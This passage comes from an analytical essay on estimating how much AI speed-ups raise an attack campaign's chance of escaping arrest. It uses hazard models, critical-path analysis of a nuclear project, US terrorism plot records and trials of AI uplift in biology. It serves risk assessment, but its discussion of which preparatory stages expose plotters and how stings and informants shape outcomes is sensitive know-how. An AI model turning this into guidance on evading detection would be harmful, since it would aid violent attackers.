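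Their version of the formula replaces the number of stages with the dispersion, d, which is the variance of the duration divided by the square of its mean:

S = (1 + hTd)^(−1/d)

This is the formula for n stages with d = 1/n, and it also works when 1/d isn't a whole number. If the length of the twelve-month campaign has a standard deviation of six months, d is 0.25, equivalent to four stages. Halving the duration then raises the chance of survival from 33% to 56%, a ratio of 1.67.

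Percentiles can also determine the spread in duration. In *Omitting age-dependent mosquito mortality in malaria models*, Iacovidou, Barreaux and colleagues (2022) matched published 10th and 90th percentiles for the malaria parasite's development time and got 31 stages, with a mean total time of 10.3 days. With that many stages, a fixed duration is a good approximation. Attack campaigns probably vary much more in length, since a single technical problem can delay the work for months.

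An assessor who estimates the mean duration T from successful attacks alone will underestimate it, because longer campaigns are more likely to end before completion. For example, if the time campaigns need is exponentially distributed with a mean of twelve months and hT is 5, the campaigns that reach completion take only two months on average. Using two months as T would put hT at about 0.8 instead of 5.

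### Hazards that rise or fall

Rodríguez writes in *Survival Models* that the constant hazard is central to survival analysis but probably too simple to be useful in applications by itself. When the hazard changes over time, the survival probability S is still e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses this form for a secret kept by a group whose size may change.

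The Weibull distribution, a standard choice for hazards that rise or fall steadily, needs one extra number, the shape β. Its cumulative hazard after a time t is (λt)^β, where λ sets the pace. As Rocke (2021), in *Parametric Survival Models*, explains, the hazard rises over time if the shape is above 1, falls if it is below 1, and stays constant if it equals 1. Replacing T with T/k gives

H after the speed-up = (λT/k)^β = H/k^β

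So the cumulative hazard falls by a factor of k^β instead of k, and the formula for the share stopped becomes (1 − c)^(1/k^β). For a campaign that starts with an H of 1, halving the duration has the following effect.

| Shape β | Hazard over time | H after halving | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | rises | 0.25 | 37% to 78% |
| 1 | constant | 0.5 | 37% to 61% |
| 0.5 | falls | 0.71 | 37% to 49% |

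If the hazard rises over time, an attacker who finishes early avoids the most dangerous part of the original period. When β is 2, the second half of that period contains three-quarters of the cumulative hazard. When β is 0.5, it contains only 29%, so the attacker has faced most of the danger by the halfway point.

An investigation that gathers evidence month by month would make the hazard rise, while early loss of interest would make it fall. In an example involving the police and courts, Rodríguez fits a Weibull model to the time until 1,445 convicts released in the United States in 1977 and 1978 went back to prison. The shape is about 0.8, so the risk fell the longer they stayed out. With that shape, halving a campaign with an H of 1 would raise survival to 56%, compared with 61% under a constant hazard. The falling risk doesn't necessarily mean that any individual's risk declined, since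 the convicts most likely to return would have gone back first.

The shape is hard to establish even with good data, as a disagreement about AI agents shows. The research organisation METR has measured how often agents complete tasks that take people from seconds to many hours. Ord had proposed that an agent's hazard of failing is constant over the length of a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape below 1 for every agent. The leading agents had shapes between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a shape of 0.37. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the hazard probably falls.

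But Hamilton also found that METR's logistic curve fitted about as well as the Weibull curve, and each was the better fit for seven models. The two curves nearly coincide where agents succeed about half the time and separate where success is very likely or very unlikely. According to Ord, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve.

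These are hazards of making a fatal mistake, but the same statistical problem applies to hazards of arrest. Records of campaigns that lasted about a year may give a good estimate of H for a year but leave β almost unknown. The shorter a campaign is than those on record, the more its estimated risk of being stopped depends on β. If a campaign with an H of 1 were done ten times as fast, its chance of ending early would be 1% with a β of 2, 10% with a constant hazard and 27% with a β of 0.5.

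When the hazard rises over time, Brand and colleagues' result that a fixed duration gives lower survival than an uncertain one no longer holds in general. Suppose β is 2 and a twelve-month campaign has an H of 0.25, so that 78% survive. If half the campaigns take six months and half take 18, survival drops to 75%, because the hazard is highest in the last months of the long campaigns. Halving the durations then multiplies survival by 1.23, slightly more than the 1.21 for a fixed duration.

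### Whether the hazard follows the calendar or the work

The factor k^β applies only if the hazard depends on the time since the start and not on the attacker's progress, as it would if an investigation began on the first day and improved every month. The hazard may instead rise because the later stages of the work are more conspicuous. An attacker who works twice as fast still has to go through those stages, but spends half as long in each.

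To see what follows, let g(u) be the hazard rate when a fraction u of the work is done. A campaign of duration T spends T × du on each small piece of the work, so

H = T × (the average of g over the whole of the work)

If every stage shortens by the same factor k, T falls by a factor of k and the average of g stays the same. H therefore also falls by a factor of exactly k, whatever the shape of g, so the constant-hazard formulas for a fixed duration give the right answer even though the hazard isn't constant.

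If the hazard in a twelve-month campaign rises in a straight line from zero to 0.167 a month, H is 1. If the rise follows the calendar, an attacker who finishes in six months never faces a hazard above 0.083 a month. The average is about 0.042, so H is 0.25 and survival is 78%. If the rise follows the work, the faster attacker goes through the whole range up to 0.167 in six months. The average stays at 0.083, so H is 0.5 and survival is 61%. For a hazard that falls with a β of 0.5, survival is lower if the hazard follows the calendar (49%) than if it follows the work (61%).

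When both kinds of hazard are present, the assessor can reduce each part by its own factor and add the results. If H is 1, with 0.5 from an investigation with a β of 2 and 0.5 from the conspicuousness of the work, halving the duration reduces the first part to 0.125 and the second to 0.25. H is then 0.375, and survival is 69%.

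## Finding which stages shorten and where the risk lies

A single speed-up factor k assumes that a tool shortens every part of a campaign equally, which few tools do. An AI model can help an attacker read, plan and calculate, but it can't make a delivery arrive sooner or cells grow faster. (In computer intrusion, where nearly all the work happens on a screen, one factor may come closer to the truth.) An assessor can allow for this by listing the campaign's stages and giving each its own duration T_i, hazard rate h_i and speed-up k_i. If the stages follow one after another, the cumulative hazard is the sum over all of them:

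H = Σ h_i T_i / k_i

A stage that the tool doesn't affect has a k_i of 1. Single events, such as purchases, add their b values to the sum undivided, because working faster doesn't remove them.

Two hypothetical groups each run a twelve-month campaign with an H of 1.26. One spends months looking for advice and recruits, so an informer is most likely to hear of the plot during planning. The other plans in private but then has to make its weapon somewhere that neighbours or suppliers may notice.

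| Stage | Months | Talkative: hazard a month | Talkative: total | Quiet: hazard a month | Quiet: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Acquiring materials | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Production | 5 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Final preparation | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Whole campaign | 12 | | 1.26 | | 1.26 |

Both groups start with a 28% chance of survival. Suppose an AI model lets each group plan four times as fast, so that planning takes one month and the whole campaign takes nine. The talkative group's H falls to 0.54 and its survival rises to 58%, while the quiet group's H falls only to 1.20 and its survival rises to 30%. An assessor who used one overall factor, 12/9 or 1.33, would estimate 39% survival for both groups.

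| Change | Talkative group | Quiet group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 28% |
| Planning four times as fast | 58% | 30% |
| Planning takes no time at all | 74% | 31% |
| Production takes four months instead of five | 29% | 34% |

The quiet group gains more from one month off production than from three months off planning, because each month saved reduces H by the monthly hazard of the stage it comes from. The ratio of the new survival probability to the old one is e raised to the sum of h_i × (time saved in stage i). An assessor can therefore calculate the ratio using hazards only for the stages that the tool shortens, though the difference in percentage points still depends on the whole of H.

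An assessor often has some idea of the total hazard but not of how it divides among the stages. Planning accounts for 76% of that total in the talkative group and 6% in the quiet one. If the assessor can't tell which share applies, the estimated chance of success after a fourfold speed-up in planning ranges from 30% to 58%.

A tool can also raise the hazard of the stage it shortens. AI companies watch for misuse, and Anthropic lists real-time classifiers and threat intelligence among the protections on its strongest models. If using a model made planning four times as fast but also quadrupled the hazard per month, the total risk during planning would stay the same.

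### Tasks off the critical path

The stages in the table run one after another, but in many projects several tasks run at once, and shortening one of them may not shorten the project. The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that sets a project's total duration. Every other task has slack, meaning it can run late by a certain amount without delaying the project.

*Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with a small project. Five four-week tasks, separated by one-week gaps, form a critical path of 24 weeks. A sixth task takes twelve weeks, runs alongside three of the others and has two weeks of slack. The paper studies delays. Delaying any critical task by two weeks delays the project by two weeks, but delaying the sixth task by six weeks delays the project by four, because the slack absorbs the other two.

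In the same project, halving the twelve-week task saves no calendar time, because the project still has to wait for the other three tasks. Halving those three shortens their chain by six weeks but the project by only two, because the project then has to wait for the twelve-week task. Halving all six tasks shortens the project to 14 weeks rather than twelve, because the four one-week gaps stay the same.

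All this assumes there are enough people to work in parallel. A lone attacker has to do the six tasks one at a time, which takes 32 weeks, so halving the twelve-week task saves six weeks. A given speed-up on one task may therefore shorten a lone attacker's campaign more than a large team's.

Saving no calendar time is not quite the same as gaining nothing. When tasks overlap, the assessor should keep the calendar hazard apart from the hazard of each task:

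H = aT + Σ h_i T_i / k_i

Here T is the length of the critical path after any speed-up, a is the hazard that applies throughout the project, and h_i is the hazard that task i adds to a. Suppose that in the small project a is 0.02 a week and the twelve-week task is conspicuous enough to add 0.03 a week. Then H is 0.84 and survival is 43%. Halving the length of the conspicuous task raises survival to 52%, even though the project still takes 24 weeks. Halving the three tasks alongside it shortens the project by two weeks but raises survival only to 45%.

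### A nuclear project as a test case

Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, applied critical-path analysis to a country's effort to build a first small batch of nuclear weapons. The model took shape in Skroch's (2004) thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *How to optimally interdict a belligerent project to develop a nuclear weapon*. Skroch noted that the method also suits chemical and biological programmes and ordinary industrial projects. Harney and colleagues estimated the time, labour, energy and money each task would take at a normal and at an expedited pace, then calculated the earliest date the whole project could finish.

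With unlimited resources and no interference, the project takes 260 weeks, or five years, and producing the nuclear material accounts for about 192 of them. Brown and colleagues estimate that a country able to buy the material would still need 208 weeks, only a fifth less. The last 68 weeks of work depend on about 140 weeks of building and equipping, which normally go on while the material is in production.

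The gain in survival is therefore smaller too. If the 260-week project had an H of 1.26 and all the risk accumulated with calendar time, its chance of survival would be 28%. Buying the material would raise that to 36%. An assessor who subtracted the full 192 weeks from the schedule would overestimate it at 72%.

Similarly, spending more on a task in the model shortens it only down to a fixed minimum. Raising the budget from 380 to 480 million dollars doesn't change the 260 weeks, but saves about ten weeks if opponents have delayed two of the tasks. An AI tool's k_i for a physical task may have a ceiling for the same reason.

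Opponents who choose the best two tasks to delay stretch the project to 356 weeks if the country doesn't notice, and to 348 if it notices and replans everything around the delays. At the same hazard per week, 348 weeks would lower survival from 28% to a little over 18%. Sanctions or sabotage that only slow a project down would therefore give other measures more time to end it.

These are calculated minimum durations, and real projects have not behaved as a purely technical model would predict. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* finds that early nuclear weapons projects all succeeded, while later ones have taken longer and failed more often. If technical difficulty mattered most, the later projects should have been quicker and more reliable than the early ones. Better technical knowledge evidently did not shorten them, which is a reason for caution about how much a tool that supplies such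 knowledge would shorten a project.

*Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015) presents a later version of the model in which the project's duration is random. A task that normally has slack may then overrun and become critical, so speeding it up saves a little time on average, though less than an equal speed-up of a task that is nearly always critical.

### When past plots did their preparation

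There is far less detail about terrorist plots, but researchers have worked out roughly when each kind of preparation takes place. In *Pathways to Terror*, Freeman, Tucker and Merten (2010) divided preparation into nine phases and looked for dates in 23 cases. Of these, 21 were terrorist attacks or plots and two were the shootings at Columbine and Virginia Tech.

| Usual time before the attack | Phases |
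|---|---|
| A year or more | Networking, training, general planning |
| Six months to about a year | Recruitment for the attack, financing |
| The last few months | Detailed planning, obtaining weapons, logistics, final preparation |

Much of the networking and training comes before anyone has decided on an attack, so it lies outside the campaign. That partly explains why these timelines look longer than Kaplan's estimated mean of 270 days for American plots. Freeman and colleagues also chose their cases for variety and for how much evidence was available, which favours large and famous attacks, and they left out events they could not date.

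They judged which phases might give a plot away using two tests proposed by the intelligence scholar Gregory Treverton: whether innocent people also do such things, and whether the authorities can see them. Obtaining weapons and making final preparations are the most distinctive. Recruitment, financing and logistics can be visible too, but renting a storage unit or moving money usually has an innocent explanation. This suggests that the monthly hazard is highest in the last few months, as it is for the quiet group.

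START's data on jihadist plots in the United States show the opposite pattern. More than half of those plots came to light when the plotters first communicated their intentions, which is the risk the talkative group faces. The two findings are compatible because only two of Freeman and colleagues' cases were plots that police broke up before an attack. People who talk too much rarely get far enough to enter a sample made up mostly of attacks. Both patterns of risk probably exist, in different attackers, and an assessor who can't tell which kind of attacker they face should fill in the table both ways.

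Groups that had attacked before carried out eight of the 23 attacks. They prepared for less time because they already had people and skills, but their final preparations still began several months before the attack, and sometimes ten to twelve. Experience is the closest thing in these records to a tool that supplies know-how, and it did not shorten the final preparations to weeks.

Detailed planning also happens in the same few months as obtaining weapons and arranging logistics. If these phases overlap, an attacker who finishes planning early may still have to wait for weapons. Some groups hold a finished plan until an outside event, such as an arrest or a political crisis, prompts them to act, and no tool shortens that wait.

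### How much time AI saves in biological work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to work alone on five tasks. Together the tasks imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone received the same four-hour introduction to AI models beforehand and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

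The main measure was completion of all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The most promising result on a single task was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues also found that the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier and in fewer attempts, but was not significantly faster at any other task or at the core sequence as a whole. The six days are an average over everyone in the trial, and people who never succeeded count as still working when it ended, so the figure mixes faster success with more frequent success. If the extra 13.5% of the AI group who succeeded had finished 20 days before the end, they alone would account for 2.7 of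 the six days. Hong and colleagues compared times for five outcomes, and with that many comparisons there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one would look this strong by luck.

Even at face value, six days is a small part of a campaign. In the twelve-month campaign with a 10% chance of ending each month, saving six days on the critical path would raise the chance of survival from 28.2% to 28.8%.

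The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the core sequence, since only nine people completed it. The researchers calculated that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, so a longer trial might have shown that AI saved time. The models are also well over a year old, which is a long time in AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case.

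Time savings are much larger when the product is a written plan. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. If 16 hours counts as two working days, the pairs worked about 36 times as fast. If the graders were estimating for one person rather than a pair, the factor is about 18.

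Nobody measured how long the work takes without AI, and guesses vary widely. The estimate Mowshowitz quotes for a newer and stronger model in November was only 15 days, which gives a factor of seven or eight. The discrepancy matters less than it seems for the two invented groups, because either factor removes most of the planning stage. The talkative group's survival would rise to 65% with the lower factor and 72% with the higher one. The quiet group's survival would be between 30% and 31% with either.

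The graders estimated how long it would take to reproduce the teams' work, but an attacker without AI might never have produced a plan that good. An attacker who would have settled for a rough plan after two weeks can save at most two weeks. One who would have done all 72.5 days of work, with all of it on the critical path, would save about 3.3 months. In the twelve-month campaign with a constant hazard, that would raise survival from 28% to 40%.

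If attackers could not have finished without a model, an assessor should record the model's help as an increase in q, not as a very large k, because there is no original duration to shorten. In the September exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants told Anthropic that they could not have completed the task without the model.

Expert ratings are consistent with this. Anthropic reported that specialists who tested Claude Mythos Preview in April said it could compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session. Biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it the same median uplift rating as Preview, 2 out of 4. Neither rating includes an estimate of the number of days saved.

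Most trials of uplift can't supply one, because they fix the time and compare the quality of the results. In the April trial of virology protocols, for instance, every participant had 16 hours. Those with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with an earlier model, but the trial didn't measure how long either group would have needed to reach the same standard. To estimate k, evaluators would have to set a standard and time how long people take to meet it, with and without the tool. MCNAIR, which published the *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, has urged Anthropic to scale up its tests with people, but larger tests would help to estimate k only if they also recorded time.

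### Waiting, procurement and manual skill

A common objection to large estimates of uplift is that the slow parts of weapons work are physical, and that reading about a technique does not replace having practised it. In the June trial in which teams planned a catastrophic scenario, Anthropic found that uplift was weakest in acquisition and production, and that every plan contained a critical gap. Its April card adds that a large gap would remain between even a perfect written protocol and its execution.

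A tool can't shorten the wait in each attempt, but it can reduce the number of attempts, so waiting is a weaker objection than it looks. Suppose that one attempt at a production step takes three weeks, nearly all of it waiting, and works one time in four. On average the step takes four attempts, or twelve weeks. If better advice raises the success rate to one in three, the average falls to nine weeks, a speed-up of 1.33, even though each attempt still takes three weeks. Speeding up all of the quiet group's production by the same factor would raise its survival from 28% to 36%, a larger gain than it gets from planning four times as fast. The smaller number of attempts at cell culture in the trial by Hong and colleagues is a hint that this can happen.

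Procurement is harder to judge because the trial left it out. Participants chose from an inventory in a fully equipped laboratory, so the results do not show whether AI would help anyone set up a laboratory. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but it requested the correct ones at about the same rate as the other group, and ordering the wrong materials sooner does not shorten a project.

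The trial supports both sides on manual skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because video better shows what healthy cells look like or how to handle them. But the researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, and more than half of the participants without AI succeeded. Lacking a teacher may be less of a barrier than many people assume, at least for some techniques.

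Experts might gain more from AI than novices, since they can tell good advice from bad. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason their results look modest beside reports of AI speeding up trained researchers. The few other studies of hands-on laboratory work were short or had no more than about ten participants. The speed-up in physical work for the attackers who could do the most harm is still largely a guess.

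Bad advice can also make a campaign longer. Reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 found order-of-magnitude errors of scale and guessed figures in its answers, which also dismissed operational obstacles until users objected. Anthropic observed that users who know how to question the model catch such errors more often, while others carry them into later work. An error caught during planning causes little delay, but one discovered in production adds weeks or months.

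Suppose that both invented groups plan four times as fast but follow a flawed plan and have to repeat two months of production. Each campaign now takes eleven months instead of twelve. The talkative group's chance of survival is 55%, still much higher than it was without the tool. The quiet group's chance falls from 28% to 21%, because it spends three fewer months on safe planning but two more on dangerous production.

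## Estimating the risk of detection and arrest from recorded plots

The worked examples so far use invented hazard rates. To estimate real ones, an assessor needs to know how long plots ran and how many the police stopped. American court records come closest to supplying both, because prosecutors have to describe what the plotters did and when. Kaplan estimated plot lengths from these records, and his method would work equally well on better data.

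### How long plots run before an arrest or an attack

Kaplan began with a New York University database of federal terrorism prosecutions between 11 September 2001 and 30 June 2011, which covers 846 defendants. Most of the defendants had no link to a specific plot against the United States. He found 26 jihadist cases in the database that involved plans to attack Americans, and added nine from a separate study of 86 American plots. For 30 of the 35, he could establish an earliest and a latest possible starting date.

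In the plot against the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey, for example, the members trained with firearms in January 2006, and one of them scouted the base in August. The arrests came in May 2007, so the plot lasted between 269 and 489 days. Statisticians call such data interval-censored because the true value lies within a known range. Kaplan assumed that the plot was equally likely to have begun on any day between the training and the scouting. If G(x) is the chance that a plot lasts longer than x days, whether it ends in an arrest or an attack, the chance that it lasts between 269 and 489 days is G(269) − G(489).

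The study period distorts the sample too. A plot that began in early 2011 could enter the data only if it ended by 30 June, so the longer plots from that time are missing. Kaplan corrected for this truncation by dividing each plot's probability by the chance that a plot with that range of starting dates would end within the study period:

likelihood of one plot = [G(c − l) − G(c − e)] / ∫ₑˡ [G(s − x) − G(f − x)] dx

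Here e and l are the earliest and latest starting dates, c is the date of the arrest or attack, and s and f are the first and last days of the study. The likelihood of the whole data set is the product of the 30 likelihoods, and the best estimate of G is the curve that maximizes this product.

Kaplan first fitted an exponential curve, which gave a mean plot length of 282 days. He then fitted a model with two phases, one for choosing a target and a method and one for arranging and carrying out the attack, with estimated means of 97 and 174 days. This model fitted so much better that he rejected the exponential (p = 0.006). A simpler version with two phases of equal mean length fitted almost as well. It gave a mean plot length of 270 days, with a standard error of 41, and put 95% of plots between 33 and 750 days. A curve with no assumed shape gave a mean of 268 days.

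With two equal phases, the monthly rate at which plots end rises over time, from about 0.04 after one month to 0.15 after nine. Most of these endings are arrests, so the risk of arrest probably rises too. But part of the rise may come from how Kaplan chose his cases. He left out people whose plans were not specific enough, and people whom police arrest in the first few weeks will seldom have a specific one.

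### What a faster plot would gain

The 270 days are the time to arrest or attack, whichever came first, so they help to estimate the hazard but are not the duration T that the work would have needed. If the five undated plots lasted as long as the others, the 35 plots ran for a total of 25.9 years. Police ended 28 of them, which gives a hazard of arrest of 1.08 a year, or 0.09 a month. The hazard of 0.105 a month in the invented twelve-month campaign is close to this, so that example is fairly realistic for this group of attackers.

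Kaplan did not calculate the gain from a shorter plot, so this is only an illustration based on his counts. Seven of the 35 plots (20%) reached an attack or an attempt. If we take 20% as the survival probability and assume a constant hazard of arrest, the formulas for fixed and varying durations give the results below.

| Duration of the work | Mean time needed | Survival if halved | Mean length of completed plots |
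|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential stage | 1,350 days | 33% | 270 days |
| Two exponential stages | 830 days | 38% | 370 days |
| Fixed | 540 days | 45% | 540 days |

The last column, for plots at their original pace, can be used to choose between the rows. Five of the seven attempts have starting dates: the shoe bomb, the Little Rock and Fort Hood shootings, the "underwear bomb" and the Times Square car bomb. Taking the middle of each range, they lasted about 190 days on average, while the 25 plots that ended in arrest lasted about 295. If every plot needed the same time, the completed ones would have lasted longer than all the others. The exponential row fits the data best, but even that row gives 270 days for completed plots, which is longer than the 190 observed. So 33% is a better guess than 45%, and the true figure could be lower.

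Five cases is a small sample, and the 20% is also uncertain. With only 35 plots, the 95% confidence interval for the share that reach an attempt is about 10% to 36%. Under the exponential assumption, halving the duration would raise the lower bound to 18% and the upper bound to 53%.

### When the police set the pace

The calculation assumes that the risk of arrest builds up at a rate that does not depend on how fast the attacker works, while the attacker tries to finish before being caught. This assumption fails in sting operations, where the police control the timing and a plotter who hurries may only be arrested sooner.

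Stings are common in the American data. In *American jihadi terrorism*, Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues (2016) found that 42% of unsuccessful jihadist plots in the United States from 1990 to 2014 relied on federal undercover agents and more than 64% involved confidential informants. If 42% of the plots that ended in arrest in Kaplan's data were stings, about twelve plots would have failed however short they were. Seven of the other 23 reached an attempt. Halving the duration would then raise the share of all plots that reach an attempt from 20% to 31%, 33% or 36% under the three assumptions, instead of 33%, 38% or 45%.

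This correction may be too large, since a faster plotter might have struck before meeting an agent. It may also be too small, because police can control the timing through an informant as well as an agent. Civil rights groups have questioned whether law enforcement largely manufactured some of the plots. A plot that would not have existed without the informant has no original duration to halve.

A plot's duration can affect its risk of detection more when no sting is involved. Gruenewald and colleagues cite earlier research which found that investigations of routine crimes foiled nearly 20% of terrorist plots, and tips from the public or informants stopped another 40%. A shorter plot leaves less time for the plotter to be caught for an unrelated crime, but duration has less effect on the risk of a tip about a particular act, such as a purchase.

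### Lone actors, groups and the length of a terrorist career

*Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States* (Smith, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reports much longer survival times, measured from each person's first preparatory act to arrest. Members of groups lasted 370 days on average, and lone actors lasted more than 1,900. Righetti, who also uses these figures, adds that 80% of the lone actors and 50% of the groups lasted more than a year.

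If the hazard is constant, it is one divided by the mean, which gives 0.19 a year for lone actors and 0.99 for groups. An effort that needs a full year would have these chances of avoiding arrest:

| | Full year | Half a year | Recorded share lasting over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actors | 83% | 91% | 80% |
| Groups | 37% | 61% | 50% |

The constant hazard fits lone actors well at the one point where it can be checked, but it fits groups badly. Half the groups were recorded as still free after 365 days, from which a constant hazard would put half-year survival at 71%. But that share, combined with a mean of 370 days, suggests a hazard that rises steeply. A Weibull curve that matches both numbers has a shape of about 2.8 and would put half-year survival at 91%. That estimate is fragile, since the shape would fall to about 1.7 if the true share were 45%.

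A more serious problem is that these durations cover whole terrorist careers, including successive attacks, rather than single plots. An arrest after a completed attack does not count as attrition. Lone actors made up 6% of the terrorists in the study but were responsible for 65 of its 264 incidents. If the 6% refers to the 314 people indicted, about 19 people carried out an average of three or four incidents each. With so few people, one serial bomber who stayed free for 17 years would add more than 300 days to the average duration.

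The sample also consists of people who were eventually caught. *The Emergence of Lone Wolf Terrorism* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2015), a longer treatment of the same material, describes them as federal "indictees". Someone who was never caught has no arrest date and can't lengthen the average, so the true hazard may be lower than the calculated one. Righetti notes that it is unclear how much illicit activity these people engaged in while free, so he treats the 80% and 50% as upper bounds on the share who would succeed operationally.

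Smith, Roberts and colleagues found no difference between lone actors and groups in how long they planned individual attacks, but groups had 8.4 recorded acts per incident and lone actors had 2.5. Groups therefore gave other people more than three times as many chances to notice them, and their hazard of arrest was about five times as high. This is roughly what we would expect if most of the risk came from acts and meetings. If so, halving the calendar time would help a group much less than the rise from 37% to 61% suggests.

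### Planning times in the American Terrorism Study

Both studies of lone actors draw on the American Terrorism Study, a database of federal terrorism cases since 1980. Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues used it in *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors* to test whether plots with longer planning fail more often. The database held 563 incidents, but only 272 had usable dates for both the incident and the preparation. The median planning time was 108 days, but a few plots that took years raised the mean to 310.

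To compare planning times with outcomes, the researchers limited the times to 1,296 days and divided them into quarters at 20, 95 and 285 days. The middle column shows the share of plots that succeeded at least partly. The last column gives a rough estimate of what that share would be if it depended only on how sophisticated the planned weapon was.

| Planning time | Successful | Expected from weapon type alone |
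|---|---|---|
| 0–20 days | 76% | 72% |
| 21–95 days | 49% | 60% |
| 96–285 days | 48% | 59% |
| 286 days or more | 47% | 54% |

The quickest plots succeeded most often, as a survival model would predict, but after three weeks extra time made almost no difference. Plots in the second and third rows succeeded equally often, whereas with a constant hazard of 0.09 a month, those in the third row should have succeeded about a third less often.

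Weapon type explains roughly half of the drop after the first row. Simple attacks take little planning, and 79% of the least sophisticated incidents succeeded, compared with about half of the others. Environmental extremists were behind many of the quick plots, and half of their attacks took 20 days or less to plan. Because short plots also tend to be simple ones, the drop doesn't show that shortening a given plot would change its chance of success.

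Differences between movements also suggest that planning time is not the main cause of failure. Far-left groups planned the longest, with 56% of their plots taking 286 days or more, and succeeded 76% of the time. Plotters linked to Islamic State never took that long and succeeded only 25% of the time. The most likely explanation is that police watched the two movements with very different intensity, so a hazard estimated for one is not a reliable guide to the other.

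The number of preparatory acts predicts a plot's success better than time does. Plots with no more than two recorded acts succeeded 69% of the time, those with three to five 58%, and those with six or more 28%. This supports a model in which each act adds to the risk of detection. But an investigation that stops a plot also uncovers what the plotters did, so foiled plots tend to have more acts on record even if acts carry no risk.

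Incidents involving four or more people succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those involving one person. The researchers had not expected larger groups to do better. They suggest that a lone attacker has to perform every conspicuous act himself, whereas a group can divide these acts among its members. The result is hard to reconcile with the very long careers of lone actors, unless those actors are a small and unusually capable minority.

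Of the acts recorded in the year before an incident, 44% fell in the last month and another 15% in the month before that. If the risk of detection and arrest rises with activity, shortening the quiet early months reduces it only slightly.

### Why the three sources disagree

The averages differ mainly because the researchers started and stopped the clock at different points.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical length |
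|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | Decision to attack | Arrest or attack, whichever is first | Mean 270 days |
| *Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism* | A person's first preparatory act | That person's arrest | Mean 370 days for groups, over 1,900 for lone actors |
| American Terrorism Study | First act preparing a given incident | Actual or planned date of the incident | Median 108 days, mean 310 |

The American Terrorism Study comes closest to measuring T, the time the work needs, because it uses the planned date even when police made arrests earlier. Kaplan's data are better for estimating the hazard. If the two sources could be combined, a plot of 108 days with a hazard of 0.09 a month would have a 73% chance of avoiding arrest, and halving its length would raise this to 85%.

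However, the combination predicts too many attempts. More than three-quarters of the plots in the American Terrorism Study took less than 286 days to plan. At Kaplan's hazard, each of these would have had at least a 43% chance of reaching an attempt, but only 20% of his plots did. Jihadist plots took longer than average, which explains some of the gap, and stings may explain much of the rest, since a plotter waiting for an agent to supply a bomb can't complete the plot alone. Planning times also vary by type of terrorism. NIJ, the research agency of the US Justice Department, found an average of 92 days for ten international terrorist incidents on American soil and 14 days for environmental ones, and warned that a few very long plots distort such averages.

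### Long survival under weak policing

All of these hazard estimates come from the United States, and most of Kaplan's cases date from a period when preventing terrorism was the FBI's top priority. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, faced far less pressure. It began trying to make biological weapons in 1990 and released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a registered religious organisation and did not raid its sites in force until two days after the attack.

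At Kaplan's hazard of 1.08 a year, a group would have less than a 0.5% chance of lasting five years. Aum's survival is therefore strong evidence that its hazard was lower, but it does not show how much lower. Even at a hazard of 0.6 a year, one group in twenty would last that long, and researchers study Aum because nobody stopped it in time. Similar groups that the police broke up in their first year would be much less well known.

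Aum's biological weapons failed for technical reasons. Righetti mentions production in conditions that were probably not sterile, unsuccessful spraying, and a lack of hands-on skill. In P = q × S, the group had a high S but a very low q for this type of weapon. Working faster would have done little for its survival, but would have allowed more attempts before the police arrived. Weak policing also gave the group more time, which let it fail with biological weapons and turn to chemical ones.

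### Plots that never enter the records

Court records leave out plots that came to nothing and were never discovered. A hazard calculated without these plots is too high, because they would add time at risk but no arrests. Suppose that another 35 plots had each run undetected for six months before the members gave up. The total time at risk would rise from 25.9 to 43.4 years, and the hazard of arrest would fall from 1.08 to 0.65 a year.

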